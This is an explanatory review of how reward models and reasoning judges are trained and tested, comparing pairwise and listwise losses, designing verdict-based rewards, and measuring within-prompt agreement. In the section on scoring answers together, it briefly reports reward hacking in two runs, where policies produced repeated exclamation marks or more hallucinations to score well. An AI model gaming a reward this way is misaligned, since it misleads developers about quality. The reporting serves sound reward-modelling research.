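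When Wang and colleagues trained policies with DPO, the type of label affected the results more than the choice of loss. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judges chat answers, the plain, margin and weighted losses gave win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, differences within the margin of error. With the plain loss, replacing the annotators' preferences with pairs derived from their ratings lowered the win rate to 32.6%. Ratings lose some distinctions, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

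The study's best-known policy result is a rise from 55.7 to 85.0 on a test called Arena Hard, achieved with the 94.1 scoring model and an optimiser called REINFORCE. PPO with the same scoring model reached 58.6. The difference between these two runs is in the policy training, so the result is weak evidence about the losses.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) had already found in *LiPO* that label strength helps. They compared pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses on summaries and dialogue, training policies directly, as DPO does, on sets of eight answers. A larger model compared every pair in a set, and each answer's label was its average chance of winning.

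In one reported comparison, a LambdaRank-style loss clearly beat both the ordinary pairwise loss and Plackett-Luce. All three did better with more than two answers per prompt, but only the LambdaRank-style loss kept improving as the lists grew. One likely reason is that it uses the gaps between the labels. Plackett-Luce and the ordinary pairwise loss treat labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, because the order is the same.

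Liu and colleagues also used the labelling model to pick the best checkpoint of each run, which may favour losses that follow its labels closely. Their policy had only 770 million parameters, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### The same rankings as pairs or as lists

A direct comparison of pairwise and listwise losses should give both the same rankings. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* includes one such test. It introduced LiRE, a method for learning from clips of simulated robots. A program compares two clips at a time in place of a human labeller. LiRE uses these comparisons to place each new clip in a ranked list by binary search, then trains a scoring model on all the pairs that the list implies.

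The developers also tried a listwise loss in the style of ListNet on the same lists. They measured how often the resulting policies succeeded at eight robot-arm tasks, with six runs per task. The averages over the tasks are:

| Comparisons | Pairwise loss | Listwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 70.1% |

The pairwise loss was better on five of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons and on six with 1,000. Almost the entire gap between the averages at 500 comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where the pairwise loss reached 79% and the listwise loss 18%. Without that task, the pairwise loss averages 74.2% and the listwise loss 74.0%. The task is also a strange test of a scoring model, because a policy trained on the true reward succeeded only 56% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, the pairwise loss stays ahead even without the button task, by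 83.1% to 76.7%.

The pairwise loss was also more stable, as the developers say, but only with the larger budget. With 500 comparisons, its results varied more between runs on six of the eight tasks.

The listwise loss was also at a disadvantage because ListNet needs ratings and the labels gave only an order. The developers had to invent ratings by spacing the ranks evenly. A Plackett-Luce loss, which needs only an order, might have done better.

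Other parts of the method made a bigger difference than the loss. The next table gives average success on four of the tasks, with 500 comparisons and a pairwise loss in every row. It compares sorted lists with separate pairs, and the usual scoring model, which outputs the logarithm of an answer's worth, with one that outputs the worth itself.

| Model output | Separate pairs | Sorted lists |
|---|---|---|
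| Logarithm of worth | 30% | 40% |
| Worth | 49% | 73% |

Sorting raised success from 49% to 73% with the same number of comparisons, even though the sorted lists contained fewer distinct clips. It also made LiRE less sensitive to random label errors than training on separate pairs did. Part of the benefit of changing the output may just be faster learning, since the difference shrank when the developers trained the scoring model for much longer.

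Katkuri and colleagues ran a more closely controlled comparison with their AI-made rankings of robot images, changing only whether they fitted each ranking whole (Plackett-Luce) or as pairs. Averaged over three tasks and rankings of three, four and five images, the policies succeeded 52% of the time with Plackett-Luce and 54% with pairs. Only one difference looked significant before correction for multiple tests, on pressing a button with five images per ranking (26% against 7%).

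The experiment had only five runs per setting, so it could have missed a real difference. Standard errors reached 22 percentage points. When the researchers cut the labelling to one ranking per round on the drawer-opening task, the pairwise version's success rates in its five runs were 0%, 95%, 100%, 0% and 80%.

The rankings were no better than single pairs. A Bradley-Terry model given one pair per call, with the same number of calls, averaged 55%, even though it used only eight images per round and the ranking methods used between 12 and 20. Longer lists should have given the evaluator more information, but either the AI labeller's rankings were too noisy or the policies' success rates varied too much for the gain to show.

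Small differences between losses can also reverse from one test set to another. *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (Fainzilber and Plavner, 2026) reports on small models trained to match patients' questions with medical procedures in an insurance catalogue. It covers 18 combinations of two models, three listwise losses and three choices of which layers to train.

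On the validation data, the average NDCG for the top three results was 0.949 for LambdaLoss (a relative of LambdaRank), 0.947 for a version of ListMLE with more weight on the top positions, and 0.946 for ListNet. Freezing the first six layers lowered the score by 0.016, about five times the gap between the best loss and the worst. The researchers then tuned the four best combinations, all of which used LambdaLoss or ListNet, and ran them on held-out test data. There ListNet scored higher than LambdaLoss, 0.961 to 0.958, but individual runs varied by about as much as that difference.

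ListNet also had the better rank correlation over the full list, 0.78 versus 0.75, although it had done slightly worse on validation. Fainzilber and Plavner did not test an ordinary pairwise loss, and an OpenAI model made all the training rankings, so the study mainly shows that the choice among listwise losses may matter little.

### Scoring all the answers together

Top-choice training appears to give much higher accuracy than Bradley-Terry training in Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *You Only Judge Once*. Their model scores answers to questions about images and videos, reading all the answers in one sequence. They trained it with a top-choice loss and compared it with an ordinary model that reads one answer at a time, which they trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives average accuracy over six tests for two base models, each with 4 billion parameters.

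| Base model | Joint reading, top-choice loss | Separate reading, Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 64.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.1 | 63.0 |

This comparison changed both the input and the loss, and the change in input probably explains most of the improvement. The top-choice loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two answers, and only 35% of the examples in the full training set had more than two. A model that reads the answers together can compare them directly, although it can compare each answer only with those before it in the sequence. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers during training to prevent position bias. Reading the answers together is also faster, by up to 3.9 times for four answers about a video, because the model processes the video only once.

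The size of the gain is uncertain too. On Qwen3-VL, separate scoring was better on three of the four pairwise tests, and joint scoring was better on the fourth and on the two tests that don't use pairs. On one of the pairwise tests, the separate model reached 88.8 with Qwen3-VL but only 64.7 with Molmo2, so the Molmo2 run may have gone badly. The joint Qwen3-VL model's results also match the paper's main results on five of the six tests. Those main results come from a training set about six times as large as the one described for this comparison, so it is unclear whether both Qwen3-VL models were trained on the same data.

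Yang and colleagues ran one comparison that changed only the loss, using joint reading and Molmo2 throughout. The top-choice loss averaged 64.8 and Plackett-Luce 63.8. They suggest that learning to identify the best answer works better than modelling the full order. But the lead comes entirely from one of the six tests, where the top-choice loss was 6.2 points ahead. On the other five, Plackett-Luce averaged 65.4 and the top-choice loss 65.3. Changing the activation function in the small network that produces the scores had effects of similar size, with averages from 60.5 to 64.8.

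The policy results have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2 with Group Relative Policy Optimization, scoring four answers per prompt. Training with the joint model's scores raised the policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, from 54.6% to 60.2%, compared with 55.8% for the separate model's scores. On LLaVA-Bench, the policy gained 4.6 points with joint scoring and lost 0.8 with separate scoring.

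The two policies were trained with different settings. The joint run updated all of the language model's weights, while the separate run trained only small added matrices. The joint run also used twice the learning rate and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The separate run was the most stable of four attempts with separate scores. Two of the four ended in reward hacking, where the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. One of these two policies answered everything with repeated exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

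None of the four attempts used the joint run's settings. Yang and colleagues attribute the joint run's stability to comparing the answers directly. This is plausible, but a more accurate scoring model could have had the same effect, and the separate Molmo2 model was much less accurate.

### The pattern across studies

The leads in this table are not comparable between rows, because the studies used different measures.

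| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Which loss won | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailleux and colleagues | Five losses | Model, explanations | ListNet | 0.12 to 0.24 in rank correlation over RankNet |
| Wang and colleagues | Regression or Bradley-Terry, each with its own labels | Prompts, answers, base model | Near tie between regression and weighted Bradley-Terry | 0.3 points, and 1.5 over plain Bradley-Terry |
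| Liu and colleagues | Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses | Answers, labels, starting policy | LambdaRank-style weighted pairs | Grew with longer lists |
| LiRE | Pairwise or ListNet-style loss | Ranked lists, policy training | Pairwise | 7.8 points with 500 comparisons, 12.8 with 1,000 |
| Katkuri and colleagues | Plackett-Luce or all pairs | Labeller, ranking length, number of calls | Neither | 2 points, well within the noise |
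| Fainzilber and Plavner | LambdaLoss or ListNet | Data, model, tuning method | LambdaLoss on validation, ListNet on the test | 0.003 in NDCG on the test |
| Yang and colleagues, joint or separate | Loss and input together | Base model, intended training data | Top choice with joint reading | 10.8 and 2.1 points |
| Yang and colleagues, loss only | Top choice or Plackett-Luce | Base model, data, joint input | Top choice | 1.0 point, all from one test |

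No loss was consistently best. Two comparisons found a large gap between pairwise and listwise training. ListNet did much better than pairwise training on template-made explanations, but a ListNet-style loss did much worse on robot clips. In the most closely matched comparisons, where both losses were used with the same rankings and the same input, the difference was too small to separate from noise or depended on a single test.

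Even allowing for the confounds, the information in the labels mattered more than the form of the loss. Weighting preferences by their strength, collecting preferences instead of deriving them from ratings, and sorting clips into lists all gave the model more to learn from, and each helped more than changing the loss did in the most closely matched comparisons. A developer with a fixed set of labels should therefore start with a loss that uses all the information in them, and tune it properly before trying another. The robot rankings show, however, that labels with more information in principle do not always produce a better policy.

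These experiments do not test the prediction that a top-choice loss separates weak answers less well than Plackett-Luce. The clean comparison by Yang and colleagues used pairs and best-of-four selection, which barely measure how well a model orders the weakest answers in a set. Its near tie is therefore evidence only about picking good answers.

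## Training judges that reason in writing

The losses described so far work because a scoring model's output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can follow the slope of the loss. A judge that writes several hundred words of reasoning and ends with "A is better" has no such output, because it samples its words one at a time and its verdict is either right or wrong.

A developer can avoid the problem by giving the judge reasoning to imitate. The loss is then the negative log probability of the supplied rationale followed by the correct verdict, which is differentiable. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge this way in *GRAM-R²*. Preference data rarely includes rationales, so they first trained a separate model on about 40,500 examples to explain a given verdict, then used it to write rationales for a million labelled comparisons. The finished judge, which was also trained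 on 1.5 million unlabelled comparisons, beat an ordinary scoring model with the same Llama base by 10.1 points on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished than the correct one. The method's weakness is that a model given the verdict in advance can write a fluent but unsound argument for it.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own reasoning and receives a reward based on its verdict. The developer chooses a rule that sets the reward for each verdict, instead of a loss on scores.

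### From a loss to a reward

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used the simplest such rule with Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each labelled pair, the judge writes G separate texts, each with its own reasoning and verdict. A verdict that matches the label earns 1 and any other earns 0. The trainer then turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

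$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right verdict then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The optimiser makes the texts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model help keep training stable.

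The advantage applies to the whole text, so careful reasoning and a lucky guess get the same credit if they lead to the same verdict. A random guess between two answers is right half the time.

Moving from a loss to a reward also changes which comparisons have the most influence. Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict on a pair with probability p. The gradient of the loss −log p with respect to the log-odds of a right verdict has size 1 − p, just as the pairwise loss's gradient does for a scoring model's margin. The average right-or-wrong reward is p, so its gradient is p(1 − p). Dividing by the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives √(p(1 − p)). *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) also derives √(p(1 − p)) as the weight for each prompt.

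| Chance of a right verdict | Logarithmic loss | Reward minus average | Reward minus average, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

With the logarithmic loss, the model learns most from comparisons it confidently gets wrong. It learns little from these when trained with the reward, and most from comparisons it gets right about half the time. This is an advantage when the label is wrong, but a serious drawback when the label is right and the model needs correcting.

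### Groups with no contrast

The pushes in the table are averages over very large groups. In a small group, all the verdicts may earn the same reward. Each reward then equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The chance of a mixed group, one with at least one right and one wrong verdict, is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that a verdict earns the reward | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
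|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 97% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% |

The last row is typical of judges that must reproduce a full ranking exactly. A reward that a judge earns 2% of the time carries 0.14 bits per verdict, compared with a full bit for a right-or-wrong verdict on a pair the judge gets right half the time. A reward that only checks for an exact match therefore loses the extra signal that full rankings provide when a loss fits the whole order.

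A good judge can still miss the exact order. In the earlier example, two like-minded labellers agreed on the full order 10% of the time and on the best answer 38% of the time. If a judge matched the labels at those rates, groups of eight judgments would contain both matches and misses 57% of the time with exact rankings and 98% of the time with top choices.

Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but they require generating more text. At p = 0.9, sixteen verdicts on one pair give a mixed group 81% of the time, while splitting them evenly between two pairs gives 1.14 mixed groups on average.

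The formula also overestimates the share of mixed groups when p is an average over many pairs. A judge with 90% accuracy might give the same verdict every time it sees a given pair, and be right on nine pairs in ten, so no group would be mixed. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, found something close to this when they trained a judge for English and Indian languages. In 78% of groups, every sample chose the same side. For groups of eight, the formula gives that share if p is 0.97 for every pair. With a right-or-wrong reward, the judge would have learned nothing from those groups, including the ones in which every verdict was wrong.

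Trainers often discard such groups and generate replacements, which takes time. In a separate run, the same team trained a policy partly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong. The trainer sampled 16 answers per question and discarded 35–49% of those groups, and each step took 2.27 times as long as in a run without them. The policy almost always solved or almost always missed about 40% of the questions. Raj and colleagues calculate that keeping only questions of medium difficulty would cut the discards more than tenfold. A developer training a judge can screen labelled pairs in the same way, by sampling a few verdicts on each pair before training starts.

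### A right-or-wrong reward on hard pairs

Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge shows how well the plain reward can work when labels are plentiful and the task is hard. The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers from the same field and period, reasons about them, and predicts which has more citations. Citation counts supplied 720,341 labelled pairs without new annotation.

The table shows accuracy for the judge with 30 billion parameters. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

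| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, the best untrained model in the comparison, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6%. The judge's starting accuracy probably helped. If every pair had been equally hard, 69.7% accuracy in both orders would imply that 73–94% of groups of eight were mixed at the start. Pairs vary in difficulty, so the real share must have been lower, but there were still plenty of mixed groups to provide contrast.

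The largest gains in the study came partly from reducing position bias. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its starting score was far below random guessing, so it must have been favouring one position or failing to give usable verdicts, and some of the gain came from correcting that.

Transfer between fields depended on the base model. After training only on computer-science papers, the 30-billion-parameter judge improved by 3.4 points in mathematics, 6.5 in physics and 7.2 in the remaining fields. These gains were between a third and a little over half of those from training on every field. But a 32-billion-parameter judge from an older model family scored 81.8% overall after training only on computer science and 81.5% after training on every field.

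Tong and colleagues also tested pairs of papers matched by author and institution, and pairs matched by topic. Judges of two sizes still gained 8.3 to 11.8 points, so they had learned to do more than recognise famous names and fashionable subjects. They may not have learned to recognise good science, because papers also attract citations for other reasons and some important papers attract few at first.

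### Partial credit

When most groups would otherwise have no contrast, the developer can use a reward with more than two values. For rankings, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) defines three rewards. Exact match pays only for the complete order. A position-weighted reward, which the paper calls Borda, pays for each answer in its correct place, with the most for first place. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, they give:

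| Judge's order | Exact match | Position-weighted | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, D, C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| B, A, C, D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| B, A, D, C | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Choosing between these rewards raises the same issues as choosing between losses. Kendall's tau counts all pairs equally, so swapping the two worst answers lowers the reward as much as swapping the two best. The position-weighted reward gives more weight to the top of the list, but it gives zero both to a ranking with two small swaps and to a complete reversal.

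*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of partial credit. Its 8-billion-parameter judge reads a written principle, a prompt and a list of answers, then writes its reasoning, a score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking. The reward includes Kendall's tau, agreement on the top answers, credit for scores close to the reference, and a penalty for reversed pairs that grows with the true gap between their scores. If three answers have true scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two.

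About 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, were enough for training. On the team's own test, accuracy on pairs rose from 71.3% to 81.9%, close to the 82.5% scored by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Language models produced the reference rankings for both training and testing, and people checked the test rankings.

Raj and colleagues used partial credit to keep learning from one-sided groups. Their judge scores two answers for helpfulness, then says which is better and by how much. Choosing the better answer earns 4 points. The reward then falls with the errors in the two scores and the stated preference. These errors are measured by Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With the standard form of that loss, a judge that picks the better answer but is off by one on all three numbers earns 2.8 points.

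When every verdict in a group is wrong, the ones that favor the wrong side least strongly lose the fewest points, so training still moves the judge in the right direction. A right-or-wrong reward can't do this because it gives all the wrong verdicts the same score.

Dividing by the standard deviation is risky when the reward gives partial credit. Suppose seven verdicts earn 3.9 and one earns 3.8 because its scores are slightly off. After division, the eighth verdict has an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong verdict among seven right ones would get under a right-or-wrong reward. Raj and colleagues therefore subtracted the average but did not divide, which leaves an advantage of −0.09.

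Their judge has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. It scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. The lead was widest on the hard questions, where style and substance point to different answers (86.4% against 77.4%). The team did not train a version without the calibration terms, so these results don't show how much the terms helped. During training, calibration kept improving but accuracy did not, so the terms may mainly have taught the judge to give better numbers. A language model made the preference labels for the Indian languages, and nobody has yet tested the judge against the preferences of people who speak them.

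*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) aims to train a judge whose scores and comparisons agree. A judge may give one answer 8 and another 6 when it reads them separately, then call them a tie when it reads them together. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a correct comparison earns a reward of 2 and a wrong one earns 0, while a score earns 2 minus its distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0. Whole-number scores therefore get partial credit only when they are off by one, which earns 1.

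The trained judge's scores and comparisons agreed with each other 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for its base model. The paper calls its reward a consistency reward, but the formula compares each output with the reference scores, not with the other output. The judge therefore becomes more consistent only as far as both kinds of output become more accurate. Leaving out the reinforcement-learning stage lowered agreement with human annotators from 76.8% to 74.5%, but the paper reports no matching figure for consistency, so the gain in consistency may have come from the two earlier training stages. *J1* (2025) directly rewards a different kind of consistency, which is reaching the same verdict when the two answers swap places.

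### Experiments that change the reward

Few published experiments change only the reward. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) come closest in *IRPM*. They trained a judge that reads one answer, writes a critique and ends with a score, using pairs of answers labelled as chosen and rejected. The judge scores each answer in a pair G times, and each score earns a reward based on how it compares with the other answer's scores. They tried five rewards on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The table describes the rewards for the chosen answer, and those for the rejected answer mirror them.

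| What earns the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| A high average Bradley-Terry probability of beating the rejected answer's scores | Training collapsed |
| Beating a large share of the rejected answer's scores | Improved on the base model, but less stable |
| Beating the rejected answer's average score | Best overall |
| Beating the rejected answer's median score | Nearly as good |
| Beating a cautious upper estimate of the rejected answer's score | Improved on the base model, but few scores earned the reward |

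The reward that failed is the one most like the standard pairwise loss. With that loss, updates shrink as the margin widens, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this effect. Suppose the judge gives the chosen answer 8, 8, 9 and 9, and always gives the rejected answer 2. The Bradley-Terry rewards are nearly equal, at 0.9975 for the 8s and 0.9991 for the 9s, but the division turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. Training then keeps pushing the scores apart long after the order is right. With the average-based reward, all four scores earn the same, so the group provides no training signal. That is a drawback when the judge is wrong, but useful here because the order is already right.

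Song and colleagues also trained other kinds of evaluator from the same base model on the same 21,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Evaluator | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, squared error | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Scoring model, Bradley-Terry loss | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
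| Judge that reads one answer | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Judge that reads both answers | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

Without this training, the base model averaged 72.9% when it reasoned and scored one answer at a time. The Bradley-Terry scoring model, which writes no reasoning, did slightly worse. Of the two trained judges, the one that read both answers did better on one test and worse on the other.

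A judge that writes a score for one answer at a time often gives two answers the same score, as happened in 8.2% of the test pairs. Averaging eight scores for each answer cut ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy over four tests from 77.2% to 81.4%, about as much as training had added.

In a smaller version of the judge, increasing the group size from two to four raised average accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%, but increasing it to eight brought no further gain. Removing the written critique lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Removing training pairs with weak preferences raised accuracy by a similar amount.

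Other studies provide less evidence. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) compared two rewards using the same data and 7-billion-parameter judge. The reward built around the labelled pairs did consistently but modestly better than the one that ranked each verdict only within its group.

Yu and colleagues found that replacing relative credit with exact matching lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 78.2%. That drop is small for such a sparse reward, but the judge still had a separate reward for format, and exact matching may have applied to each answer's score instead of to the whole list, which would make the reward less sparse. Converting the lists to pairs lowered accuracy to 73.2%. This result does not isolate the effect of listwise rewards, because the conversion also changed what the judge read during training, while the test still used lists.

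Supervised training on the same data lowered the model's score from 71.3% to 62.3%. This drop suggests a problem with the run more than a general limit of supervised training, especially since GRAM-R² did well with that method.

Format rewards can matter too, because a judge that never reaches a verdict is useless. Raj and colleagues gave unreadable verdicts a reward of −8, lower than for any readable verdict. Even so, when they limited their judge to 4,096 tokens (word pieces), its JudgeBench accuracy fell from 88.3% to 83.7% because it sometimes ran out of space. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested the effect of removing the format reward while leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on JudgeBench and the judge became more susceptible to bias, but accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 59.3% to 60.9%.

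### Pairs for a judge that reads one answer

Many judges have to check a single answer against a standard, such as whether an AI agent may take its next step. Comparisons cannot set that standard by themselves, but they can help a judge notice which differences matter. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, using supervised training on written rationales and verdicts rather than a reward based on the verdict.

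They started with single answers labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. For each answer, a language model wrote a counterfactual, a version that should get the opposite label but otherwise stay as similar as possible. A second model compared the two in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if that model confirmed the intended labels both times. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the single answers and the pairs together. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances the two labels, averaged over six criteria. In every test, the judge read one answer at a time.

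| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Separate judges for single answers and pairs, with merged weights | 86.6 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone barely helped, as one would expect if comparisons don't teach a judge where the cutoff between good and bad answers lies. Once the judge had learned that cutoff from single answers, training on pairs added 2.5 points. The gain was largest for detecting invented facts (94.9 to 99.6) and within the noise for detecting unsafe content (88.6 to 89.6).

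Zangooei and colleagues explain the result by how each kind of data shapes the loss. Pairs help if the best settings for single answers are close to the best for pairs, so that the pairs don't pull the judge away from its real task, and if the pairs bear strongly on the features that decide the criterion. Pairs made by minimal edits to the same answers are likely to meet both conditions, while unrelated preferences probably meet neither. However, the counterfactuals also gave the judge new examples to learn from. Training on them as extra single answers would show how much of the 2.5 points comes from the comparison itself.

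## Testing what the evaluator has learned

Most of the accuracies reported so far are for pairs. Pairwise tests are easy to run and score, but developers mostly use evaluators for other tasks, and an evaluator that does well on pairs can do badly on those.

### Matching the test to the use

Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Choosing at random gives an average rating of 1.5, and choosing A gives 3. An evaluator that chooses B gets 2, so it captures a third of the possible gain over choosing at random.

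| Evaluator's order | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation | Finds the best answer | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 0.8 | Yes | 100% |
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 0.8 | No | 33% |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 0.2 | Yes | 100% |

The first two evaluators have the same pairwise accuracy and rank correlation, but only the first picks A. The third is no more accurate than chance on pairs, but it is better than the second at best-of-four selection. Only the second evaluator works for filtering out the worst answer.

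The right measure therefore depends on the job:

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of N answers | Top-choice accuracy and the share of the possible gain captured |
| Training a policy | Agreement within each prompt, tie rate and score spread, on the policy's own answers |
| Ranking whole systems | Rank correlation of average scores, and the error rate on closely matched systems |
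| Accepting or rejecting a single answer | Bad answers accepted and good answers rejected at the chosen threshold |

Score spread is the typical difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt, which is small in an evaluator with compressed scores.

### Overall agreement and agreement within a prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading when the judge is used to choose among answers. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, written by Llama models of two sizes. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100, and the reference scores came with the dataset.

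The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But picking the answer the judge scored highest gave only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation combines agreement about which prompts get good answers with agreement about which answers to the same prompt are better. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model, so a judge that detects only this difference will agree with the reference even if it can't tell the four answers to a prompt apart. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores removes this effect. The correlation between the resulting scores, called the within-prompt correlation, was only 0.27.

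The two kinds of agreement combine as follows:

$$r = \sqrt{b_S\, b_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{w_S\, w_O}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $b$ and $w$ are the shares of variance between and within prompts, for the judge's scores ($S$) and the reference scores ($O$). In Landesberg's data, 74% of the judge's variance and 81% of the reference's lay between prompts, so the between-prompt weight is about 0.77 and the within-prompt weight about 0.22. Agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. With everything else unchanged, a judge that chose at random within each prompt would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41, and one that agreed perfectly with the reference within each prompt would reach only 0.63.

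The within-prompt correlation is much more useful. If scores and true quality are normally distributed within a prompt and there are no ties, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals this correlation, whatever the number of answers. Landesberg's test of five other judges on 500 of the prompts fits the rule well:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of gain captured |
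|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5's weak result is therefore not typical of all judges, but the overall correlation overstated the ability of every judge in the table. The reference scores are also only a stand-in for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so a judge could score lower for disagreeing with a mistaken reference.

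Easy test answers make the problem worse. The dataset has a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of gain captured from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by 23% on average across the five judges in the table, but left selection essentially unchanged.

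### Ties, and asking for a direct comparison

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of within-prompt comparisons, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. When GPT-5's scores differed, they ranked the two answers correctly 67.6% of the time. Accuracy falls to about 55% if each tie counts as half right, as it would with random tie-breaking.

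Landesberg had the judge compare 7,000 pairs directly, with ties allowed, to test whether it really couldn't tell these answers apart.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy when not tied | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Among the pairs with tied scores where the reference had a preference, the judge now reached a verdict 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. So it could already distinguish many of these answers, but the scoring format hid the differences. The 61% is not comparable to the main study's 21% for best-of-four selection, because it comes from choosing between two answers and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

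Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four answers, where the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the possible gain with direct comparison and 26% with separate scores. GPT-5 captured 69% and 80%, and direct comparison took about twice as many tokens. These runs had only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 80% with separate scores is far from its 21% in the main study, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the prompts, the candidates or the reference labels, so a developer would need to test both formats on the actual task.

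### Ranking whole systems

The same statistical problem arises when a judge ranks AI systems instead of answers. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested judges on 25 customer-service agents built from six companies' models. A simulated customer talked to each agent, a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 7, and a mostly automatic check recorded whether the agent had completed the task.

The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the 25 agents almost in order of their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Among the eleven best agents, the correlations for four judges were between 0.25 and 0.51, and none was statistically significant. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the main judge preferred the less successful one 31% of the time (with a wide 95% interval, from 12% to 50%). With larger differences, it did so less than 1% of the time.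 Developers choosing between two versions of a good product usually face the smaller differences.

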